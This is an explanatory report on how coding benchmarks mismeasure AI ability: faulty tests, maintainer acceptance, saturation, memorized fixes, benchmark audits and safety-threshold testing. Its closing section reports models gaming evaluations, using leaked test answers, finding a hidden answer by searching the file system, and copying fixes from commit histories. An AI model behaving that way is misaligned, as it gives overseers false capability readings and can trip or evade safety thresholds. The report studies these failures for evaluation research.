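In a small trial, Jiang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code one attempt at each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without letting it run any tests. It resolved one task, for a score of 20%, but passed an average of 80% of the tests per task. Their counts imply that an agent that left the code untouched would have averaged 93%. On one task, Claude Code passed all 644 regression tests but failed both tests for the actual fix.

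### Tests that are too weak and too strict

SWE-bench takes its tests for each issue from the pull request that fixed it. The developer who wrote them wanted to confirm that one fix worked and had no reason to anticipate every other fix, good or bad. The tests can therefore reject a correct fix or accept a wrong one.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for false accepts by having language models write tests for code that the original tests never ran. The models also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and then further tests to catch them. The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

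In one task, the software has to give a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. Those patches would fail if someone set a number as the password.

Earlier estimates of false accepts were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from one early agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed, and a study of three agents on SWE-bench Verified, in which the average was 7.8%. Added tests can also be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the human fix. They revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but the final count still depends on their judgment of what a correct patch must do.

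*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) studied false rejects. One issue in the paper is a request to stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone submits a very large number. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. A patch that returned the submitted values would stop the crash but fail the test.

One method for finding overly strict tests has two language models read each issue and its tests, and flags a task if both judge that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, it caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, even though reviewers had screened those tasks for overly strict tests. The top 30 agents resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. OpenAI's later audits also found overly strict tests among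 the tasks that models most often failed.

Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Counting these as correct would raise each agent's score by 7 to 12 points. That increase is probably too large, because looser tests can let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed.

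The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, but they do not necessarily cancel because they affect different patches. A model gains from strict tests if its patches tend to match the human author's choices, and from weak tests if its patches are careless. A score near 80% on SWE-bench Verified measures how often an agent passes these particular tests, and the share of issues it correctly fixes could be several points higher or lower.

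### Would the maintainers accept the change?

Even a perfect test suite would check only how the code behaves. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

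METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

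METR used the human patches as a baseline. The projects had already accepted all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68% this time, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still an average of 24 points below the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

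Interpreting this result depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so they were false accepts by SWE-bench's own standard. Others met that standard but were verbose or ignored the project's style, which SWE-bench isn't designed to measure. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

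METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A human developer whose change is rejected usually uses the reviewer's comments to improve it, and an agent could often do the same. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompts would solve many of the problems. The study shows what a user would get by accepting the first patch that passes the tests, without revision.

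Other features of the design could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed SWE-bench's tests. It checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but the sample was small and not random, and Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that such cases are more common.

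The choice of grader affects time horizons even more. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when graded by the automated tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR considers the gap well established but its exact size uncertain, because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks. METR found only weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the automated ones, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

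## Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the practical maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. It is contaminated when a model's training data included the benchmark's problems or solutions, which lets the model score partly from memory. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults described in the previous section, is now both saturated and contaminated, and evaluators disagree about how much of a high score on it reflects ability.

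### How a benchmark saturates

A hypothetical benchmark has 60 easy problems, 30 hard ones and 10 faulty ones whose tests reject every correct answer. Four models of increasing ability attempt it.

| Model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Faulty problems solved | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0% | 60.0% |
| B | 99% | 60% | 0% | 77.4% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0% | 87.0% |
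| D | 100% | 97% | 0% | 89.1% |

The easy problems help separate A from B, but not C from D, because C and D both solve all of them. The faulty problems keep every score at or below 90%. Model D fails hard problems less than a third as often as model C, yet it leads by only 2.1 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so C could easily come out ahead.

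Adding problems makes a difference between models easier to detect, but the number needed rises steeply as errors become rare. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as an old one, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level with one attempt per problem. They need about 200 problems if the error rates are 20% and 10%, but about 2,300 if they are 2% and 1%. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces these numbers. However, when errors are this rare, a few faulty problems can outnumber the model's real mistakes.

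Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower score, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model may still pull ahead. Their index compares the best score, s<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, s<sub>5</sub>:

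$$\text{index}=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}\right)^2\right]$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise, and the researchers class 0.7 or above as high or very high saturation. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 reached that level. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 14 of the 29 were in the very high category. Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those under two years old (54.5% against 42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

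The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of problems rather than the number itself, so 500 problems count as about 22. If the best model scored 95% on such a benchmark and the fifth best scored 90%, the index would be 0.67, just short of high saturation. With the actual number of problems, it would be 0.0001, because a five-point gap over 500 problems is much larger than the noise. When they recalculated the index with the actual numbers, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

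### Which scores reach the ceiling first

Pass@k usually saturates first, then top-1 accuracy, then pass^k. Take two models that solve every sound problem 90% and 95% of the time:

| Score | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
| Top-1 accuracy | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 points |
| pass^5 | 59.0% | 77.4% | 18.3 points |

Liu and colleagues' HumanEval results show the first part of this pattern. On the original tests, ChatGPT led CodeLlama-34B by 17 points when each model had one attempt per problem, but trailed it by one point when each had 100 attempts.

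Pass^5 shows a larger gap between the models but does not separate them more reliably. With five attempts at each of 100 such problems, the gap in average top-1 accuracy is 3.0 times its standard error, and the gap in pass^5 is 2.8 times its standard error. Both scores come from the same 500 attempts, and pass^5 widens both the gap and its standard error without adding information. If each model always solves or always fails a given problem, the three scores are equal and saturate together.

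Faulty problems can also cap the expected score at a different level for each scoring rule. If a test randomly rejects half of all correct programs, a perfect model's expected score on that problem is 50% for top-1 accuracy, 96.9% for pass@5 and 3.1% for pass^5.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI withdrew support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

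The auditors examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem that any engineer flagged. The auditors found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

| Finding | Share of audited problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
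| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

One of the 49 involves Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams to show the types programmers declare in their code. The human fix happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. A solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests check any of its behavior.

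One of the 26 comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The human fix resolved three issues with one function, but the task describes only the last, a missing root when a number is divisible by p. The tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue described in the task and failed on the other two.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that o3 tended to fail, and overly strict tests are likely to be more common among those. The auditors could also find few false accepts, because a problem with tests so weak that o3 always passed would not have been among the 138.

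If all 82 flawed problems were unsolvable and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was less than three points below that, so the slowdown looked like saturation.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Later models scored well above 84%. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9% over five runs, according to Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model). In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 other problems in every run, it must have passed an average of about 52 of the 82 flawed ones per run. For Mythos 5, the figure is about 60.

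The 93.9% score surprised a commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, who had doubted it was possible and had expected the benchmark to saturate well below 100%. The commenter used scores to estimate the length of tasks a model could complete, and pointed out that without a known saturation point those estimates "could really be anything".

One explanation is that the 84% ceiling was too low. OpenAI described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", but only impossible problems justify a ceiling. The engineers were judging whether the description and tests were fair, and a model can still solve an unfair problem, especially if it only needs the right name for one function. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those were among the 82 flawed problems, the ceiling rises to at least 89.8%.

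A second possibility is that the newer models are better at inferring what the tests require. A strong programmer who studies the surrounding code can often guess what its maintainers would call a new function, or notice related faults and fix them too. Leading agents resolved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's method had flagged as overly strict, which gives this explanation some support. This kind of inference is a real skill, but it differs from fixing a clearly described fault.

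The third explanation is memory, which OpenAI favors for GPT-5.2. One Django task requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a parameter of that name had appeared in Django around version 4.1 or 4.2, and added it. The model combined memory of Django's later history with a guess about the hidden tests.

Anthropic tested how much memorization had helped Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch was memorized. Anthropic told it to look for signs such as copied comments and to discount similarities that a competent programmer would have produced without memorization. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any tested model had a suspicious attempt, and recalculated the scores. The main setting removed 8% to 15% of the problems in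 each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on the full SWE-bench Verified set was 13.1 points. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

That is good evidence about the lead but weaker evidence about the score. The filter removed 15% of the benchmark, or 75 problems, and many of these may be among the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed. If so, Mythos Preview could score about 94% on the remaining problems even if most of its correct answers on the flawed ones came from memory. Anthropic says the results are consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder flagged problems. Settling this would require checking how many of the 82 problems the filter removed.

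Mythos Preview is clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the end of its training data, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Not all of the benchmark's problems were impossible to begin with, so the scores above 84% most likely come from a combination of better programming, better guesses about the tests and some memorization. The scores alone aren't enough to work out how much each factor contributed.

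### Probing for memorized fixes

Developers train models on public text and code, which for SWE-bench may include the original issue, the human fix, the discussion around it and the release notes. Developers try to filter out benchmark problems, for example by searching for exact matches or for "canary strings", unusual marker texts that benchmark authors insert for this purpose. But a simple rewording can defeat an exact search, and other websites often copy the material without the marker.

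OpenAI looked for memorized fixes by having GPT-5 prompt other models about each SWE-bench Verified problem. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, human fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit memorized details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, adjusting its prompts after each answer. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and researchers read the examples they published.

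| Model | What GPT-5 supplied in the published example | What the model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task identifier and part of the description | The class, the method and the exact condition that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task identifier and the purpose of the change | The file, the method and a comment word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task identifier | Details of the description, and the fix with its line numbers |

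The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model received almost nothing to work from. The Claude example is weaker than it looks. The fix deleted a block of code, and Claude quoted the deleted lines, which were in the old version of the project that every agent receives when it attempts the task. Quoting them from memory proves that Claude had seen the project's code, but not necessarily the fix.

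OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. This is well supported for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. How far memory raised their scores is a separate matter, and depends on three quantities:

$$\text{inflation}=m\,(a_{1}-a_{0})$$

Here m is the share of problems for which a model has a useful memory, a<sub>1</sub> is its success rate on those problems, and a<sub>0</sub> is what that rate would have been without the memory. If a model has useful memories of 30% of the problems and solves all of them, the inflation is 3 points if it would have solved 90% of them without the memories, and 18 points if it would have solved 40%.

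A probe provides evidence only about m, and that evidence is indirect. A model may recite a fix after 15 turns of expert questioning but not reproduce it when simply asked to repair the fault. Another may fail to recite the fix but have memorized enough of it to choose the right function name. The post gives examples of strong contamination but no count of how many of the 500 problems had it. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the probes don't establish it.

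### How memory affects each scoring rule

To recite a memorized solution, a model has to choose the right token many times in a row. Suppose a solution is 100 tokens long, the model can't solve the problem any other way, and any wrong token spoils the attempt. The table shows the scores for sampling at temperature 1.

| Probability of each memorized token | Top-1 | pass@100 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
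| 99.9% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 60.6% |
| 99% | 36.6% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 44.8% | 0.0% |

Memorizing a benchmark's answers well raises every score, including top-1 accuracy. Weaker memorization has almost no effect on top-1 accuracy, but at large k it can make a model appear to solve a problem that it can't. Pass@k curves can therefore mislead researchers who use them to find the limits of a model's ability, as in the dispute about reinforcement learning described earlier, because the model may have recalled a rare correct answer from its training data.

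Greedy decoding would reproduce all three solutions perfectly, because the memorized token is the most probable one at each step. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes how temperature affects contaminated models. With heavy contamination, a model can become more certain as it writes and reproduce even long solutions. A higher temperature makes it more likely to depart from the memorized text, and a longer solution gives it more chances to do so. The paper calls high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" for this reason. But a lower score at high temperature doesn't prove contamination, because the extra randomness can also cause mistakes in a model that has memorized nothing.

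The effect is reversed if a memorized token is only the second most probable at some step, because greedy decoding then never produces the solution, while repeated sampling eventually does.

Variation between samples can also help detect contamination. *DVD* (2026) proposes sampling many answers to the same problem and measuring how much the probabilities of their least likely tokens vary. If the model has memorized a version of the problem, some answers follow the memorized text and others drift from it, which makes those probabilities vary more. The method is meant to catch reworded copies as well as exact ones.

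Many problems don't require a model to recall the solution verbatim. Remembering the name "get_annotation" could be enough to pass the Pylint tests if the model can write the rest of the function itself. A model can easily reproduce such a short string under sampling, and the finished patch shows little sign that it was memorized.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks, 731 of which are public. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

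OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months after making it, on July 8, 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

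An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

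The reviewers found overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, descriptions that pointed toward the wrong behavior, and tests that covered too little of the requested change. Tests that cover too little make a task easier, because an incomplete fix can pass. The reviews differed most on this flaw, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

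Some flaws make tasks easier, so the ceiling can be above 70% even if 30% of tasks are broken. If we set aside the tasks with weak tests and treat all the other broken ones as unsolvable, the ceiling is about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The 80.3% score was already above both, so many tasks that reviewers considered broken must have been passable, as with SWE-bench Verified.

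OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for faults in this benchmark. According to The Stack, the audit appeared as the company released GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The audit's findings are more credible because it used outside engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings for a different fault: some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

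Filtering training data can't prevent that kind of copying, because it happens during the test. Evaluators have to remove the answers from the model's environment. When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocks sites known to discuss the questions, has another model read the transcripts, and marks any answer wrong if the model took it from such a source.

### Problems newer than the model

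The most direct defense against memorized answers is to use problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each. Evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, and add new contests as models are updated.

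The dates also reveal contamination. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model had a pass@1 of about 60% on LeetCode problems published in May 2023, but about zero on those published in September, the month the DeepSeek models came out. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published after November 2023, OpenAI's stated training cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

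GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months, which suggests that harder contests didn't cause the falls. The falls also occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable. Both facts point to memorization of LeetCode problems in particular. The size of each fall is less certain, because the benchmark has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month.

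Jain and colleagues also found models that did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on new problems. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. The pattern appeared mostly in fine-tuned open models, which the researchers suspect were overfitted to HumanEval's style of short exercise. This can happen even when the training data contains no exact copies of the test problems, and new problems reveal it only if they also differ in style.

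Recent problems protect a benchmark from contamination only until models are trained on later data. ArXivMath takes its questions from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers and releases a new set each month. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the June 2026 set, and the model scored 91.3% without tools. But its training data runs to June 2026, so Anthropic could not rule out that the data included some of the abstracts. Requiring more recent problems also typically leaves fewer to use, and the June set has only 49 questions.

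### Private and newly written tests

Evaluators can instead keep the problems secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets had little effect on saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to support a firm conclusion. Secrecy protects more against contamination than against saturation, because a model good enough to solve the problems will reach the ceiling whether or not they are public.

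Private benchmarks are often small, and outsiders can't check them for errors. RiemannBench has 25 research-level mathematics problems, on which Anthropic reports 55% for Claude Mythos 5 and 43% for Mythos Preview. With so few problems, the standard error from the choice of problems can be as much as ten percentage points. SWE-bench Pro's faults were discovered because its tasks were public and other people could run them.

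Newly written problems have no published fixes for a model to memorize, but the grader can still be wrong. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to avoid such contamination, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 67.4% on it. Anthropic read the failed attempts and found that the hidden tests often suited only one reference solution. Some of the model's programs failed because they checked their inputs more thoroughly than the task required. Anthropic has an interest in explaining its model's failures this way, but OpenAI found the same fault in both SWE-bench versions.

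### Rewritten problems

A third approach is to change the problems slightly, so that a memorized answer becomes wrong but the difficulty stays about the same. Anthropic did this with CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, after finding most of the questions with their answers in its training data. Researchers rewrote 100 of the questions, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest.

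Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. If the models had relied on memorized answers, their scores should have fallen. This suggests that a benchmark can be in the training data without much effect on the score, so finding contaminated text is not enough to discount a result. The evidence is not conclusive, since the rewritten questions may have been slightly easier, and with 100 items a score near 90% has a standard error of three percentage points.

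Many problems can't be rewritten so easily. Anthropic found a large share of the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark based on university exams and textbooks, in its training data. Only a few of the benchmark's questions had natural variants, and those would not have represented the rest, so the company left MMMU-Pro out of the report. Software tasks are even harder to vary because a new version needs a working project and new tests as well as a new description.

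### Correcting and retiring benchmarks

Audits deal with faulty problems more directly than these methods do. Experts corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a theoretical physics benchmark, because they were ambiguous or incomplete or contained typos. Anthropic now reports scores on the corrected version.

Corrections can change scores substantially. Anthropic reran Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with corrected tasks and about four times the original time limit. Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1% and GPT-5.4's from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic made both changes together, so the results don't separate their effects, but the two models had evidently been failing some tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability.

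An audit needs to check the solutions that passed as well as those that failed. Removing only the problems that models unfairly fail raises every score and leaves in place the problems whose tests accept wrong solutions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this weakness. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for patches that had passed and found that some of those patches were wrong. OpenAI argues that models can now do much of this checking, and its agents' count of flawed problems in SWE-bench Pro came within seven percentage points of the engineers' count.

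Correcting a benchmark doesn't help for long if the best models already solve nearly all the valid problems. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it considered GPQA Diamond saturated and planned to stop reporting it for future models. By September, its results summary no longer included SWE-bench Verified, though it still listed SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%. Each replacement benchmark has its own scale, so evaluators can connect its scores to the old ones only if they run some of the same models on both.

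## Using benchmark scores as capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that settles a forecast or triggers a safety decision. It turns a noisy, imperfect score into a yes or a no. A scoring detail that would move a model up one place on a leaderboard can therefore determine whether a forecast has come true or a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Metaculus's test for general AI

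On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,900 people have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system. In late 2026, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 15, 2030. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the criteria in full. One system has to meet all four:

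| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to unmask it |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | "at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy across all tasks" |
| Programming (APPS) | "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0% on interview-level problems" |

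The programming clause excludes top-k accuracy, where "the best output is selected". The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress on the model car. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

The conversation clause requires a system that can "reliably" pass, but accepts a single demonstration. If nobody counts the failed tries before the successful one, the result is pass@k with an unknown k. A system that passes one test in ten has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 tries. Unlike the benchmark clauses, the conversation and robotics clauses also accept "sufficiently similar" demonstrations.

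### How well the benchmark clauses hold up

Sampling noise is the smallest problem with the APPS clause. There are 3,000 interview problems, so a system has to solve 2,700. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{3{,}000}}\approx 0.55\text{ percentage points}$$

This is an upper limit on the variation between runs. The actual variation is smaller if the model always solves some problems and never solves others. A model with a true accuracy of 89% would reach 90% by luck in at most about 4% of runs. However, the question resolves on the first qualifying date, so if developers ran ten such models once each, the chance that at least one would reach 90% could be as high as one in three.

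Faulty tests could matter much more. If the tests for 5% of the problems reject every correct program, a system has to solve 94.7% of the other problems to score 90%. At 10%, it has to solve all the others, and above 10% no system can meet the clause by writing correct programs. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified makes flaws on this scale plausible. Weak tests make the clause easier to meet. A system that correctly solves 88% of the problems would score 90.4% if one in five of its wrong programs passed.

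Memorized solutions can also raise a system's score above the threshold. The APPS problems come from public websites and have been available since 2021, and the clause doesn't exclude remembered answers. Suppose a model would solve 85% of the problems without any memories, but remembers enough to always solve 40% of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It would score 91%.

The clause is least clear about a system that makes many attempts internally and returns one. The grader receives one program per problem, which fits the usual definition of top-1 accuracy. But the system has generated k outputs and selected one, which is close to what the clause excludes. In the APPS paper, the hidden tests select the best program, so the exclusion probably covers only oracle selection. On that reading, a system may make a thousand attempts per problem and filter them with the public examples,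 as Chen and colleagues did with Codex. The criteria set no limit on attempts or cost.

The MMLU clause has a more serious fault. About a third of the virology questions that Gema and colleagues checked have the wrong answer marked as correct, so a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 67%, below the required 75%. To pass, it would have to give some of the wrong answers that the key marks as correct. The 90% average is easier to reach, because the key is much more accurate in most other subjects.

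### What the forecast measures

A benchmark clause also works only if someone runs the benchmark. APPS is missing from the lists of capability tests in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which use newer coding benchmarks. In *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) found that researchers concentrate on a small set of popular code-generation benchmarks. The APPS results in earlier sections date from 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of whether a current model would pass.

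A narrower forecast has also been hard to resolve. Metaculus (2022) asked forecasters to predict the best top-1 accuracy that any model would reach on introductory APPS problems by 2025. The question closed to predictions in September 2025 and was scheduled to resolve on December 31, 2025, but its page still lists it as awaiting resolution. The page gives no reason, though a shortage of published results would explain the delay.

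The last criterion to be met determines the date for the general AI question. A system could pass both benchmarks years before a robot assembles the model car, or still fail on virology when it can do everything else. If the benchmark clauses cannot be applied as written, the committee can settle the question by a vote, so the exact 90.0% threshold is less decisive than it looks.

Critics object that the criteria don't match what most people mean by general AI. All the tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do an office job that requires weeks of work. A very capable system could also fail, for example because a judge identifies it as an AI by asking for help with something its developer has trained it to refuse. The critics also doubt that forecasters are predicting these criteria rather than their own idea of general AI.

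The forecast page partly supports that doubt. The main factors users list include funding, export controls, a war over Taiwan and progress on long chains of agent actions. None concerns the MMLU answer key or the APPS tests. The April 2030 estimate is therefore better evidence of when forecasters expect broadly capable AI than of when they expect a 90% score on APPS. The much smaller mirror market on Manifold shows an expected date in 2036. That date is an average, which a few very late predictions can make later, so the two estimates may differ less than they appear to.

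### Showing an ability and ruling it out

Developers use thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's main framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Earlier versions included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company.

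No benchmark measures that directly, so developers test simpler abilities and draw conclusions from the scores. The kind of score they need depends on the conclusion:

| | To show that an ability is present | To rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the test | At least as hard as the real task | Easier than the real task |
| Attempts | One verified success can be enough | At least as many as a determined user would make |
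| Elicitation | Any setup that doesn't give away the answer | The strongest setup a capable user could build |
| Typical mistakes | Lucky guesses, leaked answers, false accepts | Weak prompts, too few attempts, false rejects |

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and retries used to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations recommends the strongest credible setup for claims about what a system can do, and fixed tasks, scoring and budgets for claims that one system is better than another. A leaderboard with a fixed setup may therefore compare models fairly but understate what they can do, in which case a low score doesn't rule out a capability.

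Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test meant to rule out that a model has reached the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. It consists of small research tasks that an entry-level researcher should mostly be able to do. A score below 0.6 counts as strong evidence that the model has not reached the threshold, while a higher score only calls for closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. All three scored well below 0.6, but the result shows how a poor setup can make a stronger model look safer.

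The choice between a best score and an average also matters. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one task was to write a program that helps a weaker model play a text-based game. The model's best score was 0.925, above the threshold of 0.9, although its average was lower than that of earlier models. Anthropic also combined the highest scores from several versions of the model saved during training. Using the highest score biases results upward, which is a flaw when comparing models but a sensible precaution when trying to rule out a danger.

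High scores need checking too. On a forecasting task in the same tests, two of Sonnet 4.6's runs crossed the threshold, but the transcripts showed that the model had used the test answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a similar case, in which the model found a hidden answer by searching the file system instead of breaking into the program as intended. If one success in 30 attempts counts as a pass, a single run that exploits a loophole is enough to cause a false alarm.

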